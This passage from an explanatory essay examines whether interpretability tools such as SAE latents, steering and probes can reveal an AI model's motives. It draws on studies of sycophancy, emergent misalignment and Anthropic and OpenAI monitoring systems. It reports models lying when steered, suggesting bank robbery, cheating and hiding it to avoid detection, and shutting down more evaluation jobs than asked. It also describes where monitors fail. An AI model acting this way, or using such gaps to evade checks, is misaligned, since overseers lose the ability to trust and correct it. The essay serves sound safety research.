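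Looking for a direction outside the autoencoder's dictionary avoids the limits of its latents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on a task, and describes probes that detect it. The signal could represent the goal of getting the reward, but it could equally represent the act of cheating or the knowledge that cheating is possible. Small samples are also a problem. Templeton and colleagues computed directions by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from activations on a few positive ones, but in most of their case studies they could not steer Claude as expected along those directions.

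The training examples matter even more when the target is a motive. A probe trained to separate false praise from honest criticism will probably learn to detect praise. Researchers could instead train one copy of a model to please users and another to judge essays accurately, then compare them on essays that deserve praise, where their replies would be similar but their reasons would differ. A direction that separated the copies on these essays, and also predicted their behaviour on poor ones, would be a much better candidate for a motive.

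Finally, the motive might be a disposition spread through the model's weights, with no latent or direction of its own. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment from dispositions, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person holds even while asleep. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and dispositions in its weights.

A simple formula shows how a motive could be missing from the activations. Let h be how strongly a model represents that the user hopes for praise, and q how strongly it represents the essay's faults. Suppose the model praises the essay whenever this score is above zero:

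score for praise = a × h − b × q

The numbers a and b are weights that determine how much the user's hopes and the essay's faults count, while h and q are activations. Here are two models that represent the situation in the same way.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| User's hopes, h | 3 | 3 |
| Essay's faults, q | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of the user's hopes, a | 2 | 1 |
| Importance of the essay's faults, b | 1 | 1 |
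| Score for praise | 2 | −1 |
| Reply | Praises the essay | Criticises the essay |

An SAE on the layer that represents h and q would show the same latents at the same strengths in both models. A later layer might have a latent for the decision to praise, but that latent would represent the result of the motive rather than the motive itself. Ablating the latent for the user's hopes would lower Model A's score to −4 and stop the flattery, but that latent represents a belief about the user. Ablation can therefore identify a latent that the flattery depends on but that doesn't represent the motive.

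Researchers could still measure the motive indirectly by raising h by 1 in each model, which would raise the score for praise by 2 in Model A and by 1 in Model B. Steering would then measure how much the user's hopes affect the score, rather than show that a latent can produce flattery. In a real model, a and b could also vary with context. A latent that changed them across many conversations would come closer to a motive than a latent for praise would.

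### What steering did to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues provide causal evidence for several safety-labelled latents by fixing each one at a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it.

| Latent | Strength, compared with its maximum | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 times | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Praised a user for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
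| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 times | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 times | Revealed a word that it had claimed to forget |

The sycophancy result is the closest to the essay example. By default, Claude politely told the user that the user's saying was old and well known. With the latent forced on, it called the user an "unmatched genius". The latent can therefore produce flattery, but Claude could have been trying to please the user or just writing in a gushing tone. To test which, the latent could be kept on while the user asks for harsh criticism. Claude should become critical if it is trying to please the user, but keep gushing if only its tone has changed.

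The internal conflict result came from a case study in which researchers told Claude to forget a word. A language model can't do this while the word remains in the conversation, but Claude claimed that it had. The researchers found a latent for conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before this reply. Setting this latent to twice its maximum value at that point made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Artificially activating a different latent, one for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

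The conflict latent was active before the false claim, but strengthening it led Claude to tell the truth, the opposite of what one would expect from a motive to deceive. The latent might represent a reason to be honest that was too weak to change the answer, or it might have been active because the request posed a dilemma. It's also unclear whether the false claim was meant to deceive, since people say "consider it forgotten" out of politeness. The case study used a single prompt, so it can't show whether either latent would make Claude more honest on other topics.

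All these strengths are outside the latents' natural range, perhaps because related latents normally act together. Suppose five related latents usually fire at strength 1, and any two of their decoder directions have cosine similarity 0.64, as in the earlier example of lies. Together they move the activation by 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56 along the direction of any one of them. A researcher steering only one latent would have to raise it to 3.56 to get the same movement. This explanation applies only to latents that fire on the same tokens, and many latents produced by splitting don't.

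With the hatred latent forced to 20 times its maximum, Claude wrote abuse and then condemned it. This suggests that its other dispositions were still affecting the output, and that forcing one latent was not enough to give the model a single consistent aim.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for latents that govern behaviour broadly comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI study that used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

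To find the cause, the researchers recorded the latents' activity on 44 test prompts before and after this training. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most, then kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. Steering against these latents also reduced misbehaviour in the copies that had become misaligned.

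One of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Six others relate to sarcasm, such as sarcastic advice, understatement and scathing reviews, and the remaining three to fiction or first-person stories. None of the labels mentions deception or a wish to harm people, so a search for those words would have missed all ten. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant characters because they make such answers more likely.

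The toxic persona latent meets three of the four tests for a motive reasonably well. The change in its activity separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one in the main comparison, it was active in copies trained on very different subjects, and steering it changed the behaviour in both directions. Separate evidence, which doesn't involve latents, comes from a reasoning model that the researchers rewarded for insecure code. Its written reasoning sometimes described a "bad boy persona". The experiments did not test whether the latent's effect depends on incentives, for example whether a model under its influence lies only when lying helps it.

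But the toxic persona latent doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. Strengthening it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make its factual answers less accurate, whereas strengthening the latent for sarcasm and satire did. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate latents for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice tended to activate the latent for understatement. The misaligned copies also had different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single latent.

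Splitting could be part of the reason. A smaller dictionary might have had one latent for disreputable characters where this one had ten. The ten latents' decoder directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but not the same. Training dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer would show whether the latents merge, and whether a merged latent predicts behaviour better than the toxic persona latent does.

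The toxic persona latent can also become more active before any misbehaviour appears. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the researchers' misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the same measure. The latent is therefore useful as an early warning, but its activity alone does not show that a model is already acting on a bad motive.

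*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent in several models after similar training. Of the latents whose activity changed the most, the majority had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to things such as prompt structure. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model, while latents for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. A monitor that tracked only harmful latents would miss these decreases.

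If one latent were the motive, suppressing it during training should prevent the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two failed attempts of this kind. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised misalignment latents, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised the direction for an unwanted trait, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions. When the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* completely removed a persona subspace (a set of directions), the misbehaviour did not return in a second pass. This is better evidence that the motive corresponds to a group of directions than to any one latent.

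OpenAI researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. This quick reversal suggests that the model had kept its ordinary assistant character and that training mostly changed which character it adopted. Such a persona explains behaviour across topics, so it is closer to a motive than a "deception" latent is. But identifying the persona doesn't establish what the model is trying to achieve in a particular conversation, since a sarcastic character and a scheming one might give the same bad advice.

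The OpenAI study was also an easier case than many real investigations. The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it on demand, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. An investigator who suspects that a new model has an unknown aim may have none of these advantages.

### What developers use to judge a model's aims

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on the model's internal activity. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those on which the activity of a latent for a concept such as deception, reward hacking or awareness of being tested reached the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for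 worrying behaviour. Anthropic used similar methods in its card for Claude Opus 4.7.

A percentile threshold ranks transcripts but does not show that any of them are deceptive. If each latent flags the top 1 percent, a sample of 100,000 transcripts produces 1,000 flags for "deception" even when the model never deceived anyone. The later filtering has to pick out any real cases. If absorption kept the relevant latent from activating on a real case, filtering can't recover it unless another latent flagged the transcript.

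Anthropic's approach avoids some weaknesses of the earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic trained the SAE on a version of the model that had gone through later training. The researchers also identified the latents that mattered for a particular action by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would affect the output. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

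Such labels may describe how the model pursued a goal without identifying the goal. In its account of the card, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes early versions of the model taking reckless and deceptive actions to meet objectives users had given them. One version shut down several evaluation jobs when a user had asked it to end only one. If a latent for concealment fires while a model hides a shortcut, the model may be hiding it to finish the user's task. The same latent might fire in a model that was trying to escape supervision, but the two motives would call for very different responses.

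Anthropic has also developed a method that can describe goals in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Like an SAE, the pair is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, but it describes them in ordinary language instead of as a list of latents. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

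A sentence can express a proposition and an attitude, which a list of active latents usually can't. Anthropic's less technical account, *natural language autoencoders*, describes how the method revealed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it had cheated on a training task. The method resembles Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", in which a system would record a model's goals and judgements over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

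But the training does not directly reward faithful explanations. A model that writes fluent explanations might add a plausible motive that the activation does not contain, particularly if the rest of the text helps rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. For the flattering review, an explanation such as "the model wants to please the user" would be a hypothesis to test by changing what the user wants.

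Anthropic now gives this kind of work priority over a complete account of how its models function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says its interpretability team is focusing on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic also increasingly needs to explain incidents of misbehaviour by its models, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic is beginning to base production monitors on tools that do this, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

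Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that also starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. A probe can flag a suspicious action with little compute, while the later stages can examine the instructions, the history and the circumstances in which the model acted. These details often distinguish a model that misled a user to finish a task from one that had another aim.
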